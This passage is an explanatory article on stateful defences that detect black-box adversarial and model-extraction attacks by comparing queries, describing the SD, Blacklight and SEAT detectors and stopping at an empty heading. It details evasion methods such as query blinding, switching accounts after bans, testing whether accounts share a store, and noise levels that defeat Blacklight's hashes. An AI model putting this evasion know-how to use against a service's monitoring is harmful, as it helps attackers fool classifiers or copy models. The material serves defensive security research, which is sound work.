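# Detecting black-box attacks by the similarity of queries, and what the detectors reveal about their similarity measure

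## Query-based attacks and detectors that remember past queries

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. In a query-based black-box attack, the attacker searches for an input that the classifier gets wrong, using only the classifier's outputs for inputs the attacker chooses. The search usually takes thousands of queries, and most of them are nearly alike. A stateful defence therefore stores past queries, compares each new one with them, and bans the account or rejects the query when the match is too close. But an attacker can learn from a ban or rejection which queries the defence treats as similar. Whether such a defence is worth running depends a good deal on how much attackers can learn this way.

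### The attacker's goal and the attacker's view

Most of the research concerns images. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, treat an image $x$ as a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour channel. If $y$ is the correct class and $f_k$ is the classifier's score for class $k$, then $\hat{x}$ is an adversarial example for $x$ when

$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad \|\hat{x}-x\|_p \leq \epsilon, \qquad \hat{x}\in[0,1]^d.$$

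The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits the change so that a person would still see the original picture. The distance is the largest change to any single number when $p=\infty$, and the ordinary straight-line distance when $p=2$. With $p=\infty$, a budget of 0.05 lets each colour value change by up to about 13 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce a class that the attacker chose beforehand.

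An attacker who holds the model's weights (the white-box case) can compute directly which changes to the image will hurt the classifier most. A black-box attacker sees only the classifier's answers, which may be soft labels, giving the class probabilities, or hard labels, giving only the class. An attack usually needs many more queries when the answers contain less information. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, ran targeted attacks with a budget of 0.05 on a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The median successful attack took 11,550 queries with all the probabilities, 49,624 with only the top class and its probability, and 2.7 million with only the top class. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, gave the rate limit of Google's vision service as 1,800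 requests a minute. At that rate, 2.7 million queries take 25 hours.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who can submit millions of queries and controls many accounts and internet addresses (Sybil accounts), so that a banned attacker can continue from another account. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) also allows many accounts, but assumes that each takes resources to create, such as a working phone number or credit card, and measures a defence by the number of accounts an attack uses up. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds that the attacker can hide the attack among innocent queries. The defender owns the model, keeps its weights secret and sees every query in full, but has limited storage and does not know which attack is coming.

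### Why the queries come out nearly alike

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues break the common attacks into three operations: estimating a gradient, taking a step, and locating the decision boundary.

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the image raises some score fastest. Let $F(x)$ be the probability of the class that the attacker wants. The attacker makes $n$ copies of the image, adds to each a different list of random Gaussian noise $\delta_i$ scaled down by a small number $\sigma$, queries them all, and computes

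$$\nabla F(x) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\,F(x+\sigma\delta_i).$$

Noise that raised the probability gets more weight in the sum, so the sum tends to point along the gradient. The NES attack uses this estimator and is named after natural evolution strategies, the optimisation method it is based on. Ilyas and colleagues draw the noise in mirrored pairs, $\delta$ and $-\delta$, so that each pair contributes $\delta$ times the difference $F(x+\sigma\delta)-F(x-\sigma\delta)$. The estimator is therefore a finite-difference method, which measures a slope by comparing a function's values at two nearby points. With random noise, estimating a single gradient for a 299-by-299 image took 50 queries, while doing it one colour value at a time would take 536,406.

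Those 50 copies are almost the same picture. With $\sigma=0.001$, the setting in the experiments, the typical change to a colour value is a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Two independently drawn copies lie about 0.7 apart in straight-line distance, whereas an image with every value changed by the allowed maximum of 0.05 lies about 26 from the original. A small $\sigma$ helps the attacker because the formula measures the average slope over the region that the noise covers, and over a wide region that average is a poor estimate of the slope at $x$.

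With hard labels, the attacker has no probabilities to compare but can work close to the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer flips, because a tiny nudge to the image there can change its class. The attacker scores each nudge $+1$ if the result is adversarial and $-1$ if it is not, then averages the nudges weighted by their scores. Far from the boundary, every nudge gets the same score, so the average is useless. Chen and colleagues set the length of each nudge to the current distance from the original image divided by $d$, the number of pixel values, which is 150,528 for a 224-by-224 colour image.

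In each step, the attacker moves the image along the estimated direction. In NES the attacker changes each value by 0.01, a fifth of the budget, and clips the result to stay within the budget, so the next batch of noisy copies surrounds a point near the last one. In HopSkipJump the attacker tries a longer step first and halves it until the image is adversarial. Every trial is a query, and the steps shrink as the attack goes on.

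The attacker finds the boundary by binary search along a line from the original image, which the classifier gets right, to an image it gets wrong. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half of the line on which the answer changes, and repeats. The distance between consecutive queries halves at each step. Under the stopping rule in the HopSkipJump paper, a search for a 224-by-224 image takes 26 halvings, which leaves less than one fifty-millionth of the line.

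Li and colleagues call this closeness an invariant of query-based attacks, arguing that the attacker has to end up within the budget and so must submit at least two similar images. But the budget only requires any two queries inside it to be at most $2\epsilon$ apart, which is much looser than the spacing of NES copies, and it doesn't limit queries outside it. Most of the closeness arises because the three operations need accuracy to work well. An attacker can accept less accuracy, but will then need more queries or fail more often.

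### Six attacks

Most tests of stateful defences use the same six attacks, two of which, NES and Square Attack, need soft labels. NES repeats the gradient estimate and the step described above until the classifier gives the wrong answer. Square Attack uses no gradient. The attacker recolours a random square patch and keeps the change only if the score improves, so each query differs from the best image so far in one patch. The patch's area falls to 1/256 of its initial size over a run of 10,000 queries.

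The other four work with hard labels. The oldest is the Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. It starts from an image that is already misclassified, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping only the steps that leave it misclassified. HopSkipJump replaces the random walk with a repeated cycle of binary search, gradient estimate and step. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) keeps this cycle but draws the noise for the gradient estimate from a smaller family of patterns, such as smooth ones, because more of the gradient lies there. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) uses no queries to estimate gradients. The attacker picks a random direction, tries points along an arc in that direction, and refines the best angle by binary search.

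Feng and colleagues sort the six by the operations they contain:

| Attack | Label | Estimates a gradient | Takes a step | Locates the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | soft | yes | yes | no |
| Square | soft | no | yes | no |
| HopSkipJump | hard | yes | yes | yes |
| QEBA | hard | yes | yes | yes |
| SurFree | hard | no | yes | yes |
| Boundary | hard | no | yes | yes |

Attacks now need far fewer queries. Maho and colleagues report that the early Boundary Attack took around a million queries for one ImageNet picture, and that its successors took tens of thousands, then thousands. They designed SurFree for budgets of a few hundred to a thousand. They also point out that the techniques predate the field, since people trying to remove hidden watermarks from images were using binary search and gradient estimates against a black-box detector as early as 1997. The drop in queries is a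 problem for defenders because a shorter attack gives a detector fewer chances to catch it.

### The parts of a stateful defence

The HopSkipJump paper mentions that a service might treat a burst of similar queries as fraud. Chen, Carlini and Wagner built a detector on that idea in the same year, and Blacklight followed in 2020. Both detectors fit the same five-part scheme.

The feature extractor turns each query into a vector or a set of hashes short enough to store and compare. Raw pixels are a poor choice because adding 0.05 to every value of a 32-by-32 colour image, a barely visible brightening, moves it a straight-line distance of 2.77. The query store holds the features of past queries, either separately for each account or in one pool for all accounts. Its space is limited, so the defender must occasionally empty it or drop old entries. The similarity procedure returns the distance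 from the new query to the nearest stored entry, or the average distance to the nearest $k$ entries. If that number falls below the collision threshold, the queries collide, so a higher threshold flags more queries. The last part is the action, which is usually to ban the account or to reject the query without giving a label. Lee and colleagues also list reporting the incident to the authorities and examining the queries afterwards.

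In an invented example, a defence's feature extractor computes two numbers, the average brightness of the left half of the picture and of the right half. All accounts share a store that holds two past queries, A at (0.20, 0.70) and B at (0.80, 0.30). The threshold is 0.10, and the action is to reject the query. An attacker who submitted A now sends a slightly altered copy, which the extractor places at (0.23, 0.74). Its distance to B is 0.72, but its distance to A is 0.05, which is below the threshold. The defence therefore rejects the query, and the attacker gets no label to use in a gradient estimate. The defence still stores the new point, so later queries can collide with it too.

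Small changes to this set-up change the outcome. If the procedure averages over the two nearest entries, the result is 0.385 and the copy passes; a larger $k$ lets the attacker's first few queries through. If the attacker flips picture A left to right, the flipped version lands at (0.70, 0.20), far from everything in the store, although a classifier would very likely give it the same label. If B is a frame from a security camera and the camera's owner sends the next frame, which lands at (0.82, 0.31), the defence rejects this innocent query because it is 0.02 from B. Lowering the threshold to 0.04 lets the attacker's copy through and still blocks the camera frame. Lee and colleagues give camera footage as a real source of such false alarms.

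If a detector keeps a separate store of past queries for each account, an attacker can spread near-duplicates over several accounts so that no single store holds enough of them to raise an alarm. A shared store prevents this, but each user's pictures are then compared with everyone else's, and two strangers may well upload the same popular image, which could cause a false alarm.

### Attacks that leave nothing to match

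A detector that compares queries needs at least two similar ones to detect an attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, or takes an existing one, and uses full access to its weights to compute an adversarial example. The attacker then sends only the finished image to the target. This often works because different models trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues call this a zero-query attack and state that monitoring queries cannot detect it. In their trial on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, untargeted examples from a substitute fooled an ordinary classifier 59% or 74% of the time, depending on how the examples were made, and targeted ones did so 19% of the time. The substitute had the same training data as the target, which favours the attacker. The usual remedy is to train the classifier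 on adversarial examples from other models, which somewhat reduces its accuracy on ordinary images. The designers of both Blacklight and the 2019 detector propose combining this training with query detection.

The second gap appears when the attacker does not care which picture the classifier gets wrong. Every classifier makes some mistakes on ordinary inputs, so the attacker can send unrelated photographs until it misclassifies one. Chen and colleagues calculate that this takes about 13 images against a classifier that is right 92% of the time. The images don't need to be perturbed or similar to each other.

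## Designers' tests of a learned similarity measure with account bans

Stateful Detection (SD), the detector that Chen and colleagues built in 2019, keeps a separate query store for each account and bans the account when it detects a collision. Their main result is the number of detections, and the attacker loses an account with each one.

### How SD measures similarity

Chen and colleagues rejected plain pixel distance because slightly rotating or shifting a picture changes the distance a great deal, and attackers in their experiments could evade detection that way. With pixel distance, the service would also have to keep a full copy of every picture, which takes space and puts customers' privacy at risk. SD instead passes each picture through an encoder, a small neural network that outputs 256 numbers, and stores only those numbers rather than, for example, the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image.

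The designers started from a three-layer network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 76% accuracy, replaced its last layer, and trained it further to minimise a contrastive loss:

$$L = \|e_i-e_p\|_2^2 + \max\left(0,\; m^2-\|e_j-e_n\|_2^2\right).$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_p$ are the encodings of a training image and an edited copy of it, and $e_j$ and $e_n$ are the encodings of two different images. The first term shrinks as the encodings of the image and its copy get closer. The second penalises different images whose encodings are less than $m$ apart and is zero for all others, so pairs that are already well separated don't affect training. The designers set $m=\sqrt{10}$, about 3.16. They made the edited copies with eight random edits: two kinds of noise, shifting, rotating, cropping and resizing, multiplying all pixel values by a common factor, and changing the brightness or the contrast.

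When a query arrives, SD finds the $k=50$ nearest stored queries from the same account and averages their distances to the new one. If the average is below the collision threshold, which Feng and colleagues give as 1.44, SD flags the query. Suppose an attacker's near-copies lie 0.1 apart and unrelated pictures lie 3.2 apart. On a fresh account, the attacker can send 50 near-copies before SD has enough stored queries to compute the average, and the 51st triggers the ban. Padding the account with unrelated pictures first gets the attacker banned sooner. With 29 near-copies and at least 21 unrelated pictures stored, the average for the next near-copy is $(29\times0.1+21\times3.2)/50=1.40$, so the ban comes at the 30th near-copy.

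The designers set the threshold so that SD would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set if someone sent all of it in random order. That is 50 of the 50,000 images, and any one of those flags would get an innocent customer's account banned. The designers concede that a real service may need a lower rate. The false-alarm rate in practice is probably higher than 0.1%, because training had pushed these same images apart and because a random stream of unrelated pictures is nothing like the camera footage that Lee and colleagues give as a source of false alarms.

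The choice of $k$ was a compromise. A larger $k$ permits a higher threshold at the same false-positive rate, which forces the attacker to spread queries further apart, but it also lets every new account make more queries before it can be flagged. The permitted threshold rose steeply until $k$ reached about 50 and then levelled off.

After a detection, SD can clear the account's store. The service can ban the user at once or after a random number of further queries. The delay makes it harder for the attacker to work out which query caused the ban. The method can also be used without bans. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.detectors.black.similarity_detector*, a detector for that machine-learning framework that cites the SD paper, rejects the query instead.

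### Attacks that take no account of SD

The designers first ran two standard attacks against a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only hard labels. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen class and could change each colour value by at most 0.05. Both always succeeded. NES took about 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 detections, and the Boundary Attack took about 14,700 queries and set off 288. NES needs so many queries because the attacker has to estimate each probability by querying 50 slightly noisy copies of a point and counting how many get the target class.

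Both attacks triggered one detection for every 51 queries. SD cannot flag anything until it has stored 50 queries, so it caught both attacks as early as its design allows. The number of detections is therefore the number of queries divided by 51, and an attack that needs a tenth of the queries will use up a tenth of the accounts, even if its queries are just as easy to recognise.

### Query blinding

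An attacker who knows about SD will try to make the queries look less alike. Chen and colleagues developed a general method for this called query blinding, named after blind signatures in cryptography, where someone signs a message without seeing it. The attacker wants the classifier's answer $f(x)$ without sending $x$. A blinding function $b(x;s)$ uses a random value $s$ to turn $x$ into one or more altered images. The attacker submits these images, and a revealing function $r$ turns the answers into an estimate of $f(x)$. In the simplest version, $b$ brightens or darkens the image by a random amount, and $r$ takes the label of the altered image as the label of $x$. This works to the extent that the edit leaves the classifier's answer unchanged.

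Random edits sometimes produce two nearly identical pictures, so the attacker can compare each candidate with those already sent and redraw it if it is too close. The attacker can also generate many candidates in advance, link every pair that is too similar, and look for a large set with no linked pairs. The designers found sets about twice as large this way as by redrawing one candidate at a time.

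They tried each of the eight edits with NES, using 2 samples per probability estimate instead of 50 to make the attack harder to detect. In the first round the edits moved a picture 2.32 on average in pixel distance. Success rates ran from 0% with Gaussian noise to 55% with brightness, and each success cost between 119 and 308 detections. The encoder did no better than a simplified detector that used pixel distance, whose own threshold was 5.07, far above what these edits could reach. The designers then raised the average distance to 5.10 for the three most successful edits, and the two detectors came apart:

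| Blinding method | Success rate | Queries | Detections by SD | Detections with pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, small edits | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 263 |
| Brightness, large edits | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | 60 |
| Multiplying pixel values, large edits | 42% | 25,700 | 504 | 88 |
| Contrast, large edits | 37% | 19,100 | 375 | 85 |
| Learned auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 12 |

The counts are averages over successful runs, so they leave out the accounts that failed runs used up.

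With all the simple edits, SD still made a detection every 51 queries, so blinding gained the attacker no extra queries per account. This is unsurprising, because the designers had trained the encoder to ignore exactly these eight edits, and for the smaller versions they used the same settings in training and in the attack.

The last row comes from an attack in which the attacker learns the blinding function. An auto-encoder is a neural network that normally reproduces its input. Chen and colleagues trained a randomised one, $\alpha(x;s)$, to minimise

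$$H\big(f'(\alpha(x;s)),\,f'(x)\big)\;-\;c\,\min\left(\|\alpha(x;s_1)-\alpha(x;s_2)\|_2^2,\;d^2\right).$$

The cross-entropy $H$ is large when the altered picture is classified differently from the original. The other term rewards pixel distance between two altered versions of the same picture, up to a limit $d$. The designers set $d$ to 10 because that value worked best against the detector. The constant $c$ balances the two terms. The attacker cannot see inside the real classifier $f$, so $f'$ is a substitute trained on a tenth of the data.

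This attack succeeded 76% of the time with 97 detections, one for every 138 queries, so each account lasted almost three times as long as with the simple edits. The designers cite the 12 detections under pixel distance as evidence for the encoder, but this comparison favors the encoder. They had trained the auto-encoder to produce large pixel distances, which a detector using pixel distance was bound to miss, and the loss did not include distance between encodings. They suggest that a future attacker could train the auto-encoder against a substitute for SD's encoder, which nobody had tried when they measured the 97 detections. They judged that an attacker would need thousands of accounts to learn about the secret encoder from bans.

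### Other ways round SD

The Boundary Attack gained little from blinding. With random brightness changes it succeeded only 2% of the time, because the attack adjusts its step size according to past answers, and the changes made those answers misleading. With the auto-encoder it succeeded 61% of the time and set off 240 detections. Steps large enough to escape detection stopped the attack from converging.

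The designers also tried a hybrid attack that avoids sending near-copies. The attacker queries points scattered far enough from the original to avoid most collisions, trains a local substitute on the answers, and computes an adversarial example on the substitute. The designers gave the attacker the best distance, which a real attacker would have to guess. One attempt triggered 82 detections, the lowest count in the study, but only 14% of attempts worked, and those were untargeted. A success therefore takes about seven attempts and nearly 600 accounts.

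Soft labels are a more serious problem. If the classifier returns probabilities, the attacker can pick a random direction $v$ and query two points along it, $x+dv$ and $x+(d+\epsilon)v$, where $\epsilon$ is a small extra step. Over short distances a neural network often behaves almost like a linear function, so the attacker can extend the line through the two answers back to $x$:

$$f(x)\approx y_0+\frac{d}{\epsilon}(y_0-y_1).$$

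If the target class has probability 0.40 at the nearer point and 0.38 at the farther one, and $d$ is ten times $\epsilon$, the estimate at $x$ is 0.60. Any error in the difference also grows tenfold, so the attacker averages over several directions. The two points in each pair are close together, but one close neighbour hardly changes SD's average over 50 neighbours. Chen and colleagues report, without giving counts, that this blinding allowed soft-label NES to succeed against SD. They therefore limit their claims to services that return hard labels.

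To defend against transfer attacks as well, they put SD in front of a classifier trained on adversarial examples from other models. That training cut the success rate of transfer attacks to between 14% and 16% for untargeted attacks and to 1% for targeted ones. The error rate on ordinary images rose from 7.8% to 14.6%.

### The cost argument

Chen and colleagues estimated how much time or money an attacker would need to avoid the 97 detections. They assumed that the attacker has only one account and knows in advance which queries SD would flag. Before each of those queries, the attacker has to get the old queries out of the store. If SD keeps queries for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait 100 hours each time, for a total of $97\times100=9{,}700$ hours, or more than 13 months. If SD keeps the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker has to send 10,000 unrelated ones each time. Those 970,000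 queries would cost about $1,500 at the $1.50 per thousand that Google then charged for its vision service. Without SD, the attack would have cost about $20.

Storing the encodings of queries costs the defender little. A customer who sends Google's maximum of 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours sends 10.8 million queries. Each encoding consists of 256 two-byte numbers, so together they take up 5.5 gigabytes, which cost about $0.14 a month to store at the prices of the time.

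The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the attacker keeps using one account. Flushing a 10,000-query store costs $15 and takes 100 hours. An attacker who can get a new account for less than $15 will accept the ban and switch accounts, which also avoids the wait. The security of SD therefore depends on the price of an account, which the designers assume is substantial but did not measure. Feng and colleagues assume instead that attackers can create accounts in bulk at minimal cost.

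### The same defence four years later

The designers' 97 accounts was an upper limit on what an attacker needs, because it came from the best attack they had found. In 2023, Feng and colleagues ran the six standard attacks against SD on CIFAR-10 and needed between 2 and 21 accounts. Each attack succeeded at least 98% of the time.

| Test | Label | Goal | Queries | Accounts or detections | Queries for each |
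|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, NES | hard | targeted | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| 2019, Boundary | hard | targeted | 14,700 | 288 | 51 |
| 2019, NES with auto-encoder | hard | targeted | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |
| 2023, HopSkipJump | hard | targeted | 1,063 | 21 | 51 |
| 2023, QEBA | hard | targeted | 948 | 19 | 50 |
| 2023, NES | soft | targeted | 861 | 18 | 48 |
| 2023, Boundary | hard | untargeted | 680 | 14 | 49 |
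| 2023, SurFree | hard | untargeted | 146 | 3 | 49 |
| 2023, Square | soft | untargeted | 67 | 2 | 34 |

The last column explains the drop. The attacks of 2023 needed fewer queries, but each account lasted no longer than in 2019. Accounts would have lasted longer if the attackers had learned how SD compares pictures and kept their queries far enough apart.

Feng and colleagues had a method for learning from a defence's reactions, but they didn't use it on SD because the extra queries could have got more accounts banned than they saved. They only needed to know whether the service bans accounts and whether the accounts share a query store. To find out, the attacker sends one picture repeatedly from one account until it is banned, then sends the same picture from a second account. If the second account gets an answer, the stores are separate, and the attacker can run an ordinary attack and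 change accounts after every ban. The table's figures include the roughly 50 queries and one account that this test uses up. Excluding the test, Square Attack took fewer than 20 queries on average, so it would usually have finished before SD had stored enough queries to make its first comparison.

The two sets of tests are not directly comparable. Two of the 2023 attacks used soft labels, for which the designers had never claimed protection, and three were untargeted, which is easier. The four hard-label attacks also measured the perturbation by straight-line distance rather than by the largest change to any value. HopSkipJump and QEBA come closest to the original conditions, but they needed only about a fifth of the 97 accounts. With 20 bans, the designers' cost formula gives a wait of 83 days instead of 13 months, and a bill of $300 instead of $1,500.

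Feng and colleagues conclude from the designers' analysis that a much smaller $k$ isn't practical. Lowering $k$ would give each account fewer queries before it could be flagged, but at the same threshold it would also flag many more innocent customers. Lowering the threshold too would let the attacker keep the queries closer together without being flagged.

### The same idea against model theft

In a model extraction attack, the attacker queries a classifier to train a copy of it on the answers. In 2021, Zhang, Chen and Wagner adapted the learned similarity measure to this problem in SEAT, a detector that flags accounts with too many pairs of similar queries. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) summarises their own tests, in which SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05% of innocent accounts across 13 sets of images, and attackers who adapted to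 it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) got weaker results in *FDINET*, where they tested SEAT on CIFAR-10 against six extraction attacks. SEAT flagged between 5% and 14% of batches of 50 attack queries. With batches of 500, it flagged about 90% for the two attacks that perturb a few starting images, but only 45% and 55% for the two that draw on a large collection of ordinary photographs. The lower rates are to be expected, since unrelated photographs contain few similar pairs.

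SEAT's original procedure barely distinguished attackers from innocent users on text. When Liu and colleagues applied it to queries meant to copy language models, it flagged 15.0% of attackers and 14.3% of innocent users. They then adapted the method to text and let it flag unusually low similarity as well as unusually high. This version caught every window of traffic that came entirely from an attacker, up from 64%, but false alarms rose from 7% to 13%. Some attackers' queries were evidently less alike than those of ordinary users, the reverse of what SEAT assumes.

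Both groups were comparing SEAT with their own detectors, so they had little reason to get the best out of it, and Yao and colleagues built their own version of its encoder. SEAT's designers likewise had little reason to test it against the strongest possible attacks. A designer's test is most convincing when it reveals a weakness in the designer's own detector, as the soft-label attack on SD did, because a working attack proves the weakness no matter who found it. A favourable result is harder to rely on because it depends on how good the attacks were and on whether the service's customers resemble those in the test.

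## Designers' tests of hashed fingerprints with rejected queries

SD gives little protection when attackers can easily get new accounts. Li and colleagues designed Blacklight for that case. It keeps one store of fingerprints for all accounts and rejects the queries it detects instead of banning accounts.

### Why Blacklight ignores accounts

In the designers' example, an attacker needs 322 answers from a classifier behind SD, which bans each account after about 51 queries. The attacker sends 328 queries, gets no answer to the six that trigger bans, and finishes on the seventh account. An attacker who has measured how long an account lasts can avoid bans by sending only 30 queries from each. When the designers ran eight attacks on CIFAR-10 with a new account after every ban, SD flagged about 1% to 2% of the queries, and the attacks succeeded exactly as often as with no defence.

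Pooling all accounts in SD would close this gap, but SD's search slows down as the store grows. With a million stored queries, checking a new one took 12 seconds, while the classifier took 50 milliseconds. Comparing raw pixels took 23 minutes for one ImageNet picture. Perceptual hashes, short codes that stay nearly the same when someone resizes or retouches a picture, are much faster. Services use them to find copies of known images, but they match too many ordinary images for this purpose. One of them, dHash, flagged over 10% of photographs from Flickr and 67% of video frames.

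The designers wanted a hash that matches only near-identical pictures. They adapted a technique from programs that detect plagiarism and spam by hashing short, overlapping stretches of text.

### How Blacklight compares two pictures

Blacklight first rounds the picture coarsely. For a value $x$ on the scale from 0 to 255, it computes

$$Q(x)=\left\lfloor\frac{(x+\text{salt})\bmod 255}{q}\right\rfloor,$$

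where the bin width $q$ is 50. The salt is a secret random picture of the same size, so the bin edges differ from one position to the next. With a salt of 0, a value of 120 falls in the bin from 100 to 149 and has to rise by 30 to leave it. With a salt of 29, a rise of 1 is enough. Most tiny changes vanish in the rounding, and an attacker who doesn't know the salt can't tell which ones will survive. Blacklight uses the rounded picture only for the comparison and passes the original to the classifier.

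It then writes the rounded values in one long row and slides a window along it, one value at a time. The window covers 20 values for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, which gives 3,053 overlapping windows. Blacklight combines each window with a second secret salt and applies a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-3. Identical windows always get the same hash, but windows that differ in even one value get unrelated hashes.

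The fingerprint consists of the 50 highest hashes. Hashes behave like random numbers, so this is like drawing 50 windows at random, except that two pictures that share most of their windows also share most of their 50 hashes. An attacker without the salt can't predict which windows the fingerprint will use.

For each hash, the store lists the past queries that contain it. Blacklight looks up the new query's 50 hashes, counts how often each past query turns up, and rejects the new query if any past one shares more than 25. Li and colleagues worked out how sharply the result depends on the overlap between the full sets of hashes. If $D$ of the $N$ hashes differ, the probability of a collision is at most

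$$\sum_{k=26}^{50}\frac{\binom{N-D}{k}\binom{D}{50-k}}{\binom{N}{50}},$$

which is the probability of getting more than 25 shared hashes in 50 draws from the full set. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the formula gives about 99% when a third of the hashes differ, 44% when half do, and 0.5% when two thirds do. The designers' measurements lay close to this bound.

Looking up hashes takes about the same time however many queries are stored. With a million stored queries, an ordinary desktop processor took 4 to 8 milliseconds to process a CIFAR-10 picture, almost all of it spent computing hashes. A graphics processor took 0.4 milliseconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and 20 milliseconds for an ImageNet picture. Each fingerprint takes up 1.6 kilobytes, so 300 million images a day, the load that the designers cite for Facebook, would add 480 gigabytes of fingerprints daily.

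### Results against standard attacks

Li and colleagues tested eight attacks on four image classifiers. Six were versions of attacks already described: NES with soft labels, NES with hard labels, Boundary, HopSkipJump, QEBA and SurFree. The others were ECO, a soft-label attack that replaces the gradient estimate with a discrete search, and Policy-Driven, a variant of HopSkipJump in which a neural network learns which directions to try. They ran each attack 1,000 times per classifier, or 500 times for ImageNet, with random target classes and a limit of 100,000 queries.

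Blacklight detected every run. When it also rejected the colliding queries, no attack succeeded, although the attackers kept going after each rejection. These are the ImageNet results:

| Attack | Success with no defence | Average queries with no defence | Queries before first detection | Share of queries detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, soft label | 99% | 11,201 | 2 | 99.4% |
| NES, hard label | 20% | 63,492 | 2 | 98.2% |
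| Boundary | 74% | 67,356 | 42 | 95.1% |
| ECO | 93% | 11,304 | 2 | 99.6% |
| HopSkipJump | 99% | 12,402 | 7 | 98.7% |
| QEBA | 100% | 10,293 | 6 | 98.3% |
| SurFree | 100% | 8,783 | 7 | 97.6% |
| Policy-Driven | 100% | 10,368 | 8 | 99.1% |

The last column matters most because Blacklight doesn't ban anyone. Detecting an attack early is of little use unless it also blocks most of the queries that follow. Its lowest coverage was 64%, for the Boundary Attack on the three classifiers with smaller images, yet the attack still failed, even in a longer test with a million queries. The queries that got through were presumably the widely spaced ones from early in the search, which don't help the attacker make the fine adjustments at the end.

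Feng and colleagues also measured a 0% success rate when they ran six standard attacks against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits. Their attackers stopped at the first collision, so this confirms that the standard attacks can't finish undetected, but it doesn't test the designers' result for attackers who continue after a collision.

The designers also tested Blacklight on patches and text. Against Sparse-RS, which searches for a patch that fools the classifier on many different pictures, Blacklight detected at least 97.6% of the queries. For text, the designers replaced each word with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then rounded and hashed these numbers like pixel values. Blacklight detected at least 99.7% of the queries in three attacks on a classifier of film reviews, with a false-positive rate of 0.49%, and again none of the attacks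 succeeded.

### False alarms

On the test images for the four classifiers, Blacklight's false-positive rate was below 0.1%. The designers then tested collections with more natural repetition. When they sent a million ImageNet training pictures without clearing the stored fingerprints, Blacklight flagged 0.37%. On Flickr photographs, 80,000 for each of 20 keywords, the rate averaged 0.37% and ranged from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". The rate was 1.74% for about 554,000 frames from videos of celebrities.

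The designers removed exact repeats before measuring the false-alarm rates for Flickr and video, but Blacklight as described would reject these too. There were about 1,036 repeats per Flickr keyword and 33,227 among the video frames, and counting them as false alarms would raise the two rates to about 1.7% and 7.3%. A service could avoid most of these rejections by saving its answers and reusing them for identical pictures, which would tell an attacker nothing new. A false alarm is also less harmful than under SD, because the customer loses one answer but keeps the account.

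Blacklight has far fewer false alarms than dHash because its fingerprint is sensitive to small changes. Two photographs of the same snail differ in almost every window, and so do two frames of a video if the camera moves a little. But an attacker can exploit this sensitivity by making the queries slightly less alike.

### Evasion and the perturbation budget

Li and colleagues argued in an earlier version of the paper that evading detection conflicts with the perturbation budget. But the budget applies only to the final example.

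Even pictures within the budget don't have to collide. This can be checked with an approximate calculation that assumes pixel values are spread evenly within their bins. An evenly distributed salt would make that assumption true. Suppose the attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, on the scale from 0 to 255, to a picture already in the store. The average size of a change is about $0.8s$. A value moves to another bin with probability of about $0.8s/50$, so a window of $w$ values keeps its hash with probability $(1-0.8s/50)^w$. The expected number of matching hashes is therefore about

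$$50\left(1-\frac{0.8s}{50}\right)^{w}.$$

| Noise as a share of the range | Noise on the 0–255 scale | Matches with windows of 50 | Matches with windows of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.255 | 41 | 46 |
| 0.002 | 0.51 | 33 | 42 |
| 0.005 | 1.275 | 18 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 2.55 | 6 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 12.75 | 0 | under 1 |

The top row is the NES setting described earlier. The noisy copy has 41 matches out of 50, well above the limit of 25, so Blacklight rejects it. With ten times as much noise, an ImageNet picture has only about 6 matches and gets through. The formula ignores a narrow extra bin at the top of the scale. Including it would lower the 41 matches to about 39.

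Noise of 0.01 is only a fifth of the usual budget of 0.05. At the full budget, almost no hashes still match, so Blacklight can fail to link an adversarial example to the original even when the two are close enough for the attacker's purposes. For ImageNet, the average number of matches falls to 25 at noise of about 0.0034, which is less than one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

The calculation also explains how Blacklight catches NES. Each NES step changes every value by 0.01, which leaves about 4 matches on ImageNet, so successive points of the search don't collide even in the unmodified attack. The collisions come from the 50 noisy copies around each point. Avoiding them requires stronger noise, which reduces accuracy. The budget doesn't determine how much accuracy the attacker can lose and still succeed, so that has to be tested by experiment.

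In the version presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, Li and colleagues describe a conflict between evading detection and making progress with the attack, instead of the contradiction they had claimed earlier. They concede that a future attack without near-identical queries would get past Blacklight.

### The designers' adaptive tests

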